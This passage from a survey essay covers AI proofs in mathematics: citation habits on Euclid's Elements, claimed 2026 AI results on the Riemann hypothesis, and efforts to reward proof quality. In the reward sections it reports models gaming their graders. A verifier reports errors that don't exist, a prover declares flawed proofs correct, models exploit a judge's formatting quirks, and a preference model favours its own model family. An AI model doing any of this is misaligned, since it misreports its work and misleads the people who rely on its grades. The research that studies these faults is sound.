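Both of these studies compare proofs by their form. Li, Zhou and colleagues instead examined which earlier results a proof relies on, in a system where those choices are easy to trace. They had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Euclid's proofs and their citations came from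 Thomas Heath's English edition.

The researchers measured the similarity of two proofs by the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of results that the proofs cite,

J(A, B) = (number of results in both sets) / (number of results in either set).

If one proof cites four results, another cites three, and they have two in common, the index is 2/5, or 0.4. The index averaged about 0.68 between runs of Opus and about 0.37 between an Opus run and Euclid. The other two models showed the same general pattern.

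The models' proofs share a tendency that Li, Zhou and colleagues call "building from the ground up". About 40% of Opus's citations, and almost half of GPT-6 Astra's, go to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Proposition 5.18 is an extreme case, in which the AI proof and Euclid's have a similarity of zero. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof verifies the result directly from the definition of proportion. A reader who wants to know why the proposition holds might well prefer the direct proof.

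Part of the gap in citations arises because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid's text leaves many definitions unmentioned. A model acting as judge found that about 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's route but cited it at a different level of detail. Another 27% took a different route, and 5% had exactly the same citations. Even when only citations of earlier propositions were counted, the models cited more basic results than Euclid did. In the proofs that took a different route, about 47% of the models' extra citations were results on which Euclid's own sources ultimately depend. In those cases the model was often proving again what Euclid had already proved as a separate proposition.

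The comparison between 0.68 and 0.37 is also somewhat unfair, because the first number measures how closely three runs of one model resemble each other, while the second measures how closely that model resembles one ancient author. Modern mathematicians might differ from Euclid just as much, and a mathematician who proved the *Elements* twice would presumably cite much the same results both times. The study shows that the models have a stable style, but not that every human style differs from it.

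### What causes the differences?

In Lean, automatic tactics account for about a third of the distance that Aryal measured between the steps of OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's. A difference in the age of tools can also look like a difference in style. Mathlib recently replaced the omega tactic with a newer one that does the same job, but OpenAI's library still uses omega. This raised the measured distance by 13% until Aryal counted the two tactics as one.

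The prompt also matters, though it changes some habits more than others. When Petrov and colleagues asked for proofs with less calculation, the median model's rating for computational ease rose by 250 points and its accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. A strong request for brevity raised conciseness by 1,114 points but lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, because models began to skip steps that the proof needed. Users can therefore reduce much of the wordiness by changing the prompt. Prompting had less effect on the habit of building from the ground up. When Li, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer mature, previously proved propositions, its citations barely changed. Under all the prompts they tried, 42% to 48% of its citations were still to the foundations.

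The influence of the training text is harder to determine. The models have almost certainly read the *Elements*, so imitation should have made their proofs more like Euclid's. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people cite established theorems to save effort, while a model treats every item on its list alike. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. School exercises and lecture notes that justify every small step could have taught the models the same habit.

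The findings of the three studies are consistent with the idea that rewarding correctness produced these styles, since a reward based only on correctness doesn't penalize a redundant claim like h3 or a page of coordinates. But none of the studies varies the reward, so they can't show that it caused the styles. The same proofs would appear if the base model already wrote that way and training had not changed its style.

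Two comparisons suggest that the reward is not the only cause of clutter in models' proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs are on average 3.5 times as long as they need to be and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only 1.4 times, although Google and DeepSeek have both trained models on rule-checkable rewards, so such rewards evidently allow very different styles. People also leave clutter when a proof only has to pass the checker. In the human research projects, 26% of the proofs are larger with their claims than without them, twice the share in Mathlib, whose reviewers have proofs shortened and rewritten before accepting them. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to compare a base model's correct proofs with those it writes after reinforcement learning, as the experiments on diversity collapse did for the range of methods.

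## Have AI systems had mathematical insights all the same?

A proof with a cluttered presentation can still rest on a brilliant idea. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had expected to need new ideas. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the view that training for correctness leaves models short of insight, so it matters what they contain and where it came from.

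### What the systems proved

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

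Many of the problems were important. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu wrote that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in the field. Henry Wilton, who cared a lot about more than a dozen of the problems, found at a glance that the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines and came without a written paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checkers accepted it and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude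 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and that six checkers accepted the short version too.

A proof can settle a famous problem without containing an illuminating idea, so one has to look at how these proofs work.

### Old tools with an unexpected reach

The October result that drew the most attention concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used to study the prime numbers. For s greater than 1 it is

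ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and Riemann extended it to complex numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, the Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros matter because each one adds a ripple to the count of primes. A zero with real part b can make the number of primes below x stray from its expected value by roughly x^b, so a zero far to the right would mean very irregular primes.

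Mathematicians already knew that the real parts of these zeros lie between 0 and 1, but they had excluded zeros only from a narrowing region along each edge of this strip. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the October theorem limits the error in the estimate of this count to roughly 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis, proved six weeks later, lowers the limit to roughly 10⁴⁰.

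Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but the AI's proof needed none. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relied in part on techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

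The paper does prove a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full hypothesis. So specialists were surprised mainly by how much one could prove by combining familiar tools.

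### One trick, two distant problems

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised some of his own ideas in OpenAI's proofs. A favourite trick of his is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of the Earth) with a related object divided into layers. The construction comes from ergodic theory, which deals with long-run averages.

A circle gives an idea of why such a swap can help. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest number of pieces that make up a space. A circle needs at least one, however it is cut. The swap replaces the circle with the surface of a doughnut, filled with lines that wind around it forever without closing up. Each lap of a line corresponds to one trip around the circle. Cutting the lines into pieces 1,000 laps long gives an average of 1/1,000 of a piece per lap, and longer pieces bring the average as close to zero as one likes.

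Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in a later paper. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 on its list. Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that the solutions were "deeply creative" and that the two problems could not be farther apart.

Much of what mathematicians mean by insight is seeing that an idea applies somewhere unexpected. Here the model found new uses for Sauer's idea. Sauer's praise carries some weight because few people are better placed to judge how hard those uses were to see, although it came in the first days after the release.

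### The idea behind the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof may contain a newer idea. It derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so that (x − 3)², for example, has the zero 3 twice. If someone can build a non-zero polynomial of degree 100 that has every solution of an equation as a zero 20 times, the equation has at most 100/20 = 5 solutions. For the same degree, more repetition gives a tighter bound.

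Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear how to apply the method to the primes. Alpöge had seen in a simplified setting how Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, might supply a substitute. The full proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift stands in for one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts, or 100,000 when X is 10 billion. Alpöge chose the setting and was astonished by the suggestion. However, this division of credit comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

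Other mathematicians are still checking whether this picture explains the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of AI models. The 22 November version derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements without fully proving any of them. Two days later, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof's length, breadth and rough state made it impossible to say whether it contained new ideas for other areas.

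Williams also recalls a March interview in which Terence Tao said that a proof of the hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. If Tao was right, the proof must contain one or the other. The 7/8 theorem makes a connection look more likely, since experts had expected new concepts there but found hidden links between old ones. Tao's first impression, given in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also suggests a connection, because the proof seemed to him to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory and symmetry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said the argument draws on most of the number theory of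 the past 50 years.

### Is a new combination a new idea?

AI-assisted work on fluids in the same months stayed closer to familiar methods. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved, with significant AI input, that the equations for several kinds of fluid can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained the strategy, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier. One starts with a flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple takes over, and one then adds a still finer ripple. The ripples barely affect the larger flow, which keeps the construction under control. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rougher force, so Tao credited Alpöge and Buckmaster with pushing an existing approach further. In November the pair proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which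 describe fluids with friction, can break down without any outside force. They found an approximate solution by computer and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, a strategy Tao described as one of the expected paths.

Verdicts on the October results vary much more. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) that one of OpenAI's proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the 7/8 theorem was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, by quite a margin. But Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the same theorem's originality, though they add a question mark.

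These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Lichtman was describing what the proof achieved, while the less favorable one was about the parts it was built from. If discovery means choosing worthwhile combinations, as Henri Poincaré held, the 7/8 proof is a discovery of the normal kind. Sauer cites the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. If a proof lacks insight because its parts were already known, then much of the best human work lacks it too.

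The recombination view is more convincing as a claim about how a system finds the right combination. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a useful combination, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and a proof checker can pick it out. The proof may be as illuminating as any other, but the system has shown less judgment than a mathematician who finds it on the tenth try.

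Brute force of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole October release. Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of computation per result rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. However, OpenAI says the 7/8 theorem did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computation.

### Gangloff's four kinds of creativity

The most detailed argument that current models only recombine dates from 18 August 2026, before any of these results. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, divides the sources of new mathematical ideas into four kinds and makes a prediction about each:

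| Kind | How the idea arises | Example | Can current models do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Someone turns a mathematical practice into an object of study | Alan Turing modelled a clerk who follows a rulebook, and so invented the Turing machine | No |
| Analogical | Someone imports a structure from science | Kolmogorov and Sinai adapted entropy from physics to tell abstract systems apart | Perhaps, once models can simulate and experiment with the physical world |
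| Problem-driven | A concept emerges from work on a problem | Évariste Galois used groups to explain which equations have solutions in radicals | They can find an example or counterexample, but not a new organising theory |
| Bridging | Someone connects distant fields | A model found a correlation between two descriptions of knots, and a mathematician then built the theorem behind it | They can match quantities that are already computable, but not build missing machinery |

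Gangloff thinks that skill in one kind does not carry over to another. Gangloff argues that models recombine learned moves and search among objects of a known type, so they cannot invent a new type of object however long they run. The main evidence was that nearly all the headline results of self-directed AI discovery had been examples or constructions. Gangloff admits that this pattern does not prove the claim, and says it would be refuted if search alone produced a genuinely new concept, or if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable.

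The October release shows that models are good at much more than finding examples, but it does not show that they can supply new concepts. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, and most proved or disproved general statements in other ways. However, OpenAI chose the problems, whereas Gangloff's pattern concerned systems that choose what to look for. Proving a general theorem is also different from inventing a theory, as Galois did.

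The 7/8 theorem is harder to classify. Making two existing methods compatible sounds like building missing machinery between them, which Gangloff considers out of reach, but Dunn describes a synthesis of known ideas, which sounds like recombination. Gangloff gives no rule for how much new machinery counts as building, and grants that every new definition is made of old pieces at some level. The proposed sign of a real concept is that it is short and that people reuse it to prove things they could not prove before. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the 7/8 theorem, though a paper can cite a theorem without reusing the idea behind it.

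The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is the best candidate for a new device. It takes only a few lines to describe, and it would pass Gangloff's test if mathematicians used it elsewhere. It would still not be a clean refutation, because Alpöge guided the work, so search alone did not produce it. Claude had less guidance in its earlier attempt at the hypothesis. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a different result, which the company presented as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas.

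None of the autumn results is an obvious example of reflexive or analogical creativity. We can infer little from this about what the models can do, because nobody posed a problem of the form "find a practice worth formalising". As Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts, mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. A weaker version of Gangloff's claim still stands, but there is much less support than there was in August for the stronger version, that certain kinds of mathematics are out of reach in principle.

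### A test that leaves little to borrow

A fairer test would use problems with no relevant tricks in the literature. In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) try to provide one using equations about an unknown operation ◇ that combines any two elements of a set.

Some equations are too strong to be interesting. If x = y ◇ z holds for all x, y and z, then all elements are equal, so the set has only one. Other equations are easy to satisfy, such as x = x ◇ y, which holds on any set if ◇ always returns its left-hand input. Austin laws lie between these extremes. An Austin law holds on some infinite set but on no finite set with two or more elements. Such laws exist because infinite sets lack a property that finite sets have. If a map from a finite set to itself never sends two elements to the same place, it must reach every element. On the whole numbers starting from 0, the map that adds 1 never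 sends two numbers to the same place, but it misses 0.

Each ALPS problem is a law for which an automated prover has already ruled out finite solutions with more than one element. The model must either prove that the law forces all elements to be equal, which takes deduction, or construct an infinite structure that satisfies the law. No computer can list every value of ◇ on an infinite set, so the model has to invent a rule that generates the values and show that the rule works in every case. Lean checks the deductions and an automated prover certifies the structures, so no human judges the answers.

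Xie and colleagues generated 10,474 candidate laws, and 7,483 passed the screening for finite solutions. Automated provers showed that 3,080 of these force all elements to be equal, and found infinite structures for 262. The remaining 4,141 form the test pool. Eight configurations of the best provers settled only 2.2% of the pool, and twenty times as much computation settled another 0.6%. The strongest language model tested succeeded in 14% of the proof instances and none of the construction instances.

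That score of zero is the most direct evidence here that models lack creativity. It also fits poorly with Gangloff's account, in which models are best at finding examples, unless an infinite structure counts as a new type of object. The evidence is limited, though, because ALPS accepts a structure only if the automated prover can certify it, so it could reject a correct one. The October and November proofs came from internal models, which the score does not cover. And a law that standard provers fail on may not take creativity to solve.

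Still, the contrast with the October release is suggestive, because OpenAI's model could draw on Sauer's trick and on Dunn and Radziwiłł's techniques, while a freshly generated ALPS law has no literature. If the best current models also score near zero on construction, that would suggest their strength is finding unexpected uses for existing ideas. A high score would be strong evidence against the recombination view.

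### Did rule-checkable rewards produce these proofs?

Training on correctness may explain the results, but this is a guess, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the rewards they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The explanation is plausible because rule-checkable rewards are standard in published research, and hard problems can select for insight when only a good idea solves them.

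The material OpenAI published concerns how it ran the model. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with short summaries of the model's attempts at the same ten problems. Readers can't tell from either whether the training reward came from answer matching, a proof checker, a judge model or human ratings. The Riemann proof is even harder to trace to a reward. Torres cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts most of OpenAI's October results, which each came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

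The ideas could have come from at least four sources: the human mathematics in the training text, the reinforcement learning, the search during the attempt, and the people guiding it. Wilton stresses the training text, and complains that OpenAI's models learned to reason by copying work that mathematicians had made freely available. The model probably learned Sauer's trick from that text. The source of the leap to problems 207 and 335 is less clear. A correctness reward might have taught the model to try distant techniques, or the base model might already have tended to do so and needed only enough attempts.

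To separate these explanations, a developer would have to give the same open problems to a base model and to versions of it trained with different rewards, and allow each the same amount of search. If the version trained only on rule-checkable rewards succeeded, that would show that such rewards can be enough, but if the base model did equally well, that would show that the ideas did not come from the rewards. Outsiders cannot tell from the October and November proofs whether the companies also trained their models on expert ratings of promising ideas.

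## Can the quality of a proof be turned into a reward?

Several research teams have tried to reward more than a correct result. Each attempt relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. Some proxies are simple counts, such as the number of steps in a proof, while others depend on a model's rating of the proof. Many of the rewards that sound most like judgments of quality are actually better tests of correctness.

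### Rewarding short proofs

Length is the simplest proxy for a proof's quality, because a computer can measure it as reliably as it can check the proof. AlphaProof rewards shorter proofs by penalizing every tactic. Chen and Jiang give the penalty as 1 point per tactic, so a proof with 10 tactics scores about −10 and one with 40 about −40.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to add such measures to the usual reward for a valid Lean proof. One counted tactics, on the view that fewer tactics often mean more elegant reasoning. Another rewarded powerful tactics, which can replace dozens of manual steps. The extra rewards brought no obvious improvement.

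Length matters more when a proof has grown far beyond what anyone would read. The prover Seed-Prover solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 4,357 lines of Lean, 16 times as many characters as the same argument in ordinary language. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs like this one. The model receives a valid proof x and writes a new proof y of the same theorem. If Lean accepts y and it is no longer than x, the reward is the fraction of the length removed:

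R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|.

Otherwise the reward is 0. The length |x| is the number of tokens in the Lean code, excluding comments and line breaks. Cutting a 200-token proof to 80 tokens gives a reward of 0.6, and cutting it to 150 gives 0.25. A 20-token proof that Lean rejects gets 0.

Gu and colleagues started from 145,000 proofs written by another model, so nobody had to supply examples of good shortening. They first used expert iteration, in which the model wrote four shorter versions of each proof. They used Lean to find the shortest valid version, then trained the model to imitate those that were at least a fifth shorter than the original. They also tried reinforcement learning with the reward above and groups of eight attempts. They subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so tiny reductions in length had little effect on training.

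Reinforcement learning shortened proofs the most in a single attempt. On proofs from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems in Lean, it removed 63.6% of the length on average, compared with 49.0% for expert iteration. When the best of 32 attempts was kept, expert iteration did slightly better, removing 72.3% compared with 70.9%. It also did better on PutnamBench, a set of harder university-level problems, removing 26.3% compared with 21.1%. The loss of variety seen when training for correctness therefore also appears when the reward is for brevity.

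For the largest cuts, the researchers used the model trained by expert iteration and fed it the shortest valid proof it had found so far, again and again:

| Source of the proofs | Number | Average length before | Average length after | Average cut per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87% |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| IMO 2025 | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49% |

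These percentages are averages over proofs, and they are slightly higher than the overall saving because long proofs shrank less than short ones. The total length fell by 78% for the MiniF2F proofs and by 45% for the PutnamBench proofs. After the process, the proof of the first IMO problem still had more than 20,000 tokens.

### Are shorter proofs faster to check, or clearer?

Shorter proofs were usually faster to check. Lean checked 114 of the 194 MiniF2F proofs more than 10% faster after they were shortened, and 56 of them more than 50% faster. But some became much slower to check, typically because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short brute-force command, such as one that tries every whole number in a range.

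Gu and colleagues then ran the same procedure using a count of Lean's computational work instead of proof length. The short but slow proofs disappeared, and 138 of the 194 became more than 10% faster. They were slightly longer than the proofs selected by length. So the procedure improves whichever quantity it measures, and the side effects depend on that choice.

It is much less certain whether the proofs became clearer. Some of the cuts must have helped, since the first stage of the process deletes tactics that have no effect. The shortened proofs were also better training material, raising another model's score on MiniF2F by about 2%. But neither result shows that a mathematician would understand the shorter proofs sooner.

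A call to a powerful tactic can even shorten a proof by removing the explanation. Take the calculator numbers from earlier, which are divisible by 37 because their digits are evenly spaced. Here is a complete Lean proof for the three rows of the keypad:

```
theorem keypad : ∀ n ∈ [123321, 456654, 789987], 37 ∣ n := by
  decide
```

The tactic `decide` settles the question by calculation. A proof that showed the role of the even spacing would need several more lines, so a reward for brevity would favour the `decide` proof, which explains nothing. Gu and colleagues themselves list needlessly strong automation among the faults of model-written proofs, but a reward based on token count gives a model no reason to avoid it.

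### Rewarding thoughts that lead to a known proof

A developer who has a good human proof can use it as a guide without defining what makes it good. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called JEPO. The model first writes out some reasoning, c, about a problem x. The training software then calculates how probable the model would find the reference answer or proof, a*, after that reasoning. The reward for the reasoning is

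log π(a* | x, c),

where π is the model's probability. Suppose the reference proof has 100 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 after one line of reasoning and 0.6 after another, the rewards are about −69 and −51, and training reinforces the second. The model also learns directly to write the reference proof after its own reasoning.

JEPO is named after Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the logs of a set of probabilities is never larger than the log of their average. The method aims to raise the log of the average probability of a*, but its simple version raises the average of the logs instead. If two lines of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logs is −1.20. The simple version therefore penalises one bad line of reasoning heavily even when the other works well.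 A second version, which takes the log of the average over several samples, did better in the experiments.

On MATH, where a program can check the answers, this second version performed about as well on unseen problems as reinforcement learning with answer matching. On a collection of proofs, where answer matching doesn't work, the model trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to unseen human proofs than one trained by simple imitation. But in one run on MATH, the share of correct answers in training fell slightly towards the end, which Tang and colleagues compare to a model over-optimising a flawed reward.

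The likelihood of a reference proof measures how closely a model's reasoning matches that proof, so its usefulness as a reward depends on the reference. In the tournament problem, a reference proof that counts eliminated players would reward reasoning that leads to that idea. If the reference added up the rounds, reasoning based on elimination would usually make it less probable and earn less reward, even though elimination is the better idea. JEPO may teach a model the insight in good human proofs, but it offers little reward for improving on them.

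### Judges that read the whole proof

A judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, can grade a proof without comparing it to a reference proof. It can also correct a rule-based checker's mistakes. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. Human labelers found that o3 was right in 94% of them.

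Aggarwal and colleagues also trained their own judge. They rewarded a model for correctly judging answers that had a known verdict, then used its comparisons between several attempts to reward another model. This worked better than fixed rules or reward models that output a score without reasoning. On the mathematical problems, though, the judge still only decided which answer was right.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further and graded complete proofs written in ordinary language. Their rubric gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts used it to score proofs of competition problems, and a verifier model learned to predict their scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output follows the required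 format.

A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while reporting errors that don't exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

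The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also has to grade its own work, because earlier versions tended to declare their proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. The reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment),

where the accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between two scores, multiplied by a rating of the self-assessment's reasoning. If that rating is always 1, the rewards are:

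| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model receives a higher reward for reporting that its proof failed than for presenting it as correct, and a still higher reward for finding and repairing the mistake. In the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced the experts' labels. With extensive search at test time, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that reinforcement learning can work on proofs that no fixed rule can grade.

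However, the rubric covers correctness and completeness, so both solutions to the tournament problem would score 1. The instructions ask the model for an "easy-to-follow" solution, but the three scoring levels reward ease of reading only as far as each step is clearly justified. The rubric may even encourage clutter, because omitted details can halve the score and citing a published result earns full marks only if the model also proves it. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro nevertheless wrote the most concise proofs in the ProofRank comparison, so if the company kept this rubric, something else outweighed any pressure to include more detail.

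The same limit applies to work that builds on DeepSeekMath-V2. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training first by answer matching, then in a stage that targets "proof quality". In the second stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 scores each solution 0 or 1. This tests correctness better than answer matching does, but it cannot rank one correct proof above another. The paper warns that such a reward takes more compute and is more vulnerable to the judge's quirks, which a model can exploit by changing a proof's formatting instead of improving the proof.

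*FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on 250 pairs of formal proofs, and here too "preference" means correctness. The bad proofs contain realistic errors, inserted using five methods. General-purpose reward models did better than specialised theorem-proving models. A good score would not show that a model could recognise which of two valid proofs is more illuminating.

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, suggest a reward model that estimates a proof's coherence "or even elegance" to guide training with little compute, but they report no experiment to support the idea. The obvious way to build such a model would be to train it on people's choices between proofs. This kind of preference model gives each proof a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction of which proof people will choose. Training adjusts the scores until the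 predictions fit the choices, and the model can then score proofs that nobody has rated.

### How much of a preference can people write down?

A rubric would be easier to inspect than a preference model, but it can reward only what someone has put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much this leaves out. They gathered 317 million judgments that people had made for their own reasons in seven fields. Those in mathematics included decisions to accept contributions to Mathlib and choices of the best answer on Mathematics Stack Exchange.

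They predicted these judgments in three ways. The first used only what they call verifiable measures, which a program can compute, such as whether a formula is correct. The second added what they call articulable criteria, which are written in words and applied by a language model. For the third, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the texts and judgments themselves, so that it could also learn patterns that nobody had described. Any improvement in this full model's predictions over those based on the written criteria may reflect tacit preferences, which people share but cannot easily express.

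The comparison uses a measure called AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture is

(AUC of written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For example, if the written criteria reached 0.66 and the full model 0.70, the share would be 0.16/0.20, or 80%. In mathematics, the written criteria did not account for 8% to 26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. For peer review and fiction, that figure was 34% to 39%.

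The gap was larger when more people took part in a judgment. Selections by experts, such as prizes, were easiest to explain in words, and crowd votes were hardest. This slightly favours rubrics for mathematics, because most developers would presumably rather follow experts than a crowd.

On Mathematics Stack Exchange, correctness alone was a poor predictor of which answer was accepted. Programs that check correctness had an AUC of at most 0.55, while the best written criteria reached about 0.65. One of these criteria, "brief, inevitable, clear argument", closely resembles two of G. H. Hardy's, economy and inevitability. The checks may have done badly partly because most answers on the site are correct, so people choose between them on other grounds. Correctness is also hard to check by program when a proof is written in ordinary prose.

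The researchers estimated how much any criteria they had missed could improve predictions by checking how often their search was still finding new ones. If a fraction m of the latest suggestions is new and the latest round improved predictions by G, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about G × m/(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and G = 0.01, that is only 0.0025. The estimate assumes that a search finds the more useful criteria first, though the researchers tested how far this assumption could fail. Better instructions and stronger judges did not eliminate the gap either.

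A learned preference model can pick up any signal that helps predict a choice, including the time of day someone posted a text. The full model's AUC for predicting upvotes on short stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 when Spangher and colleagues removed such irrelevant signals. On questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange, the full model also favoured answers written by its own family of models, so the researchers had to exclude those answers.

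Even so, the full model matched people's choices more closely than the written criteria did. When the two selected different answers to a mathematical question, the accepted answer was the full model's selection 1.4 times as often as it was the written criteria's. Spangher and colleagues also had both models rank the same AI-generated answers. The full model's top-ranked answer was typically about 70% of the way up the written criteria's ranking, while the written criteria's top-ranked answer was only about 60% of the way up the full model's. Selecting by written criteria therefore seems to miss some qualities that people like but have not described.

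The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train any model on these preferences, so the loss during real training could be larger or smaller. They also do not claim that tacit knowledge accounts for the whole gap. In mathematics, the judgments only partly reflect insight, because a student may accept the answer that solves a homework problem instead of the one that explains the most.

### Can a word game teach creativity?

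Another approach avoids grading proofs by training creativity on a task with a clear outcome, in the hope that it carries over. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, May 2026) did this with Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single word as a clue to several target words. For instance, "platform" could connect chair, altar and stage. The clue must not lead the other player to the remaining words on the board.

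The model practised both roles. When it gave a clue, a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the guessing. If T is the set of target words, N the set of other words and G the set of guesses, the reward is

|T ∩ G| / |T| − |N ∩ G| / |N| − |G \ (T ∪ N)| / |G|.

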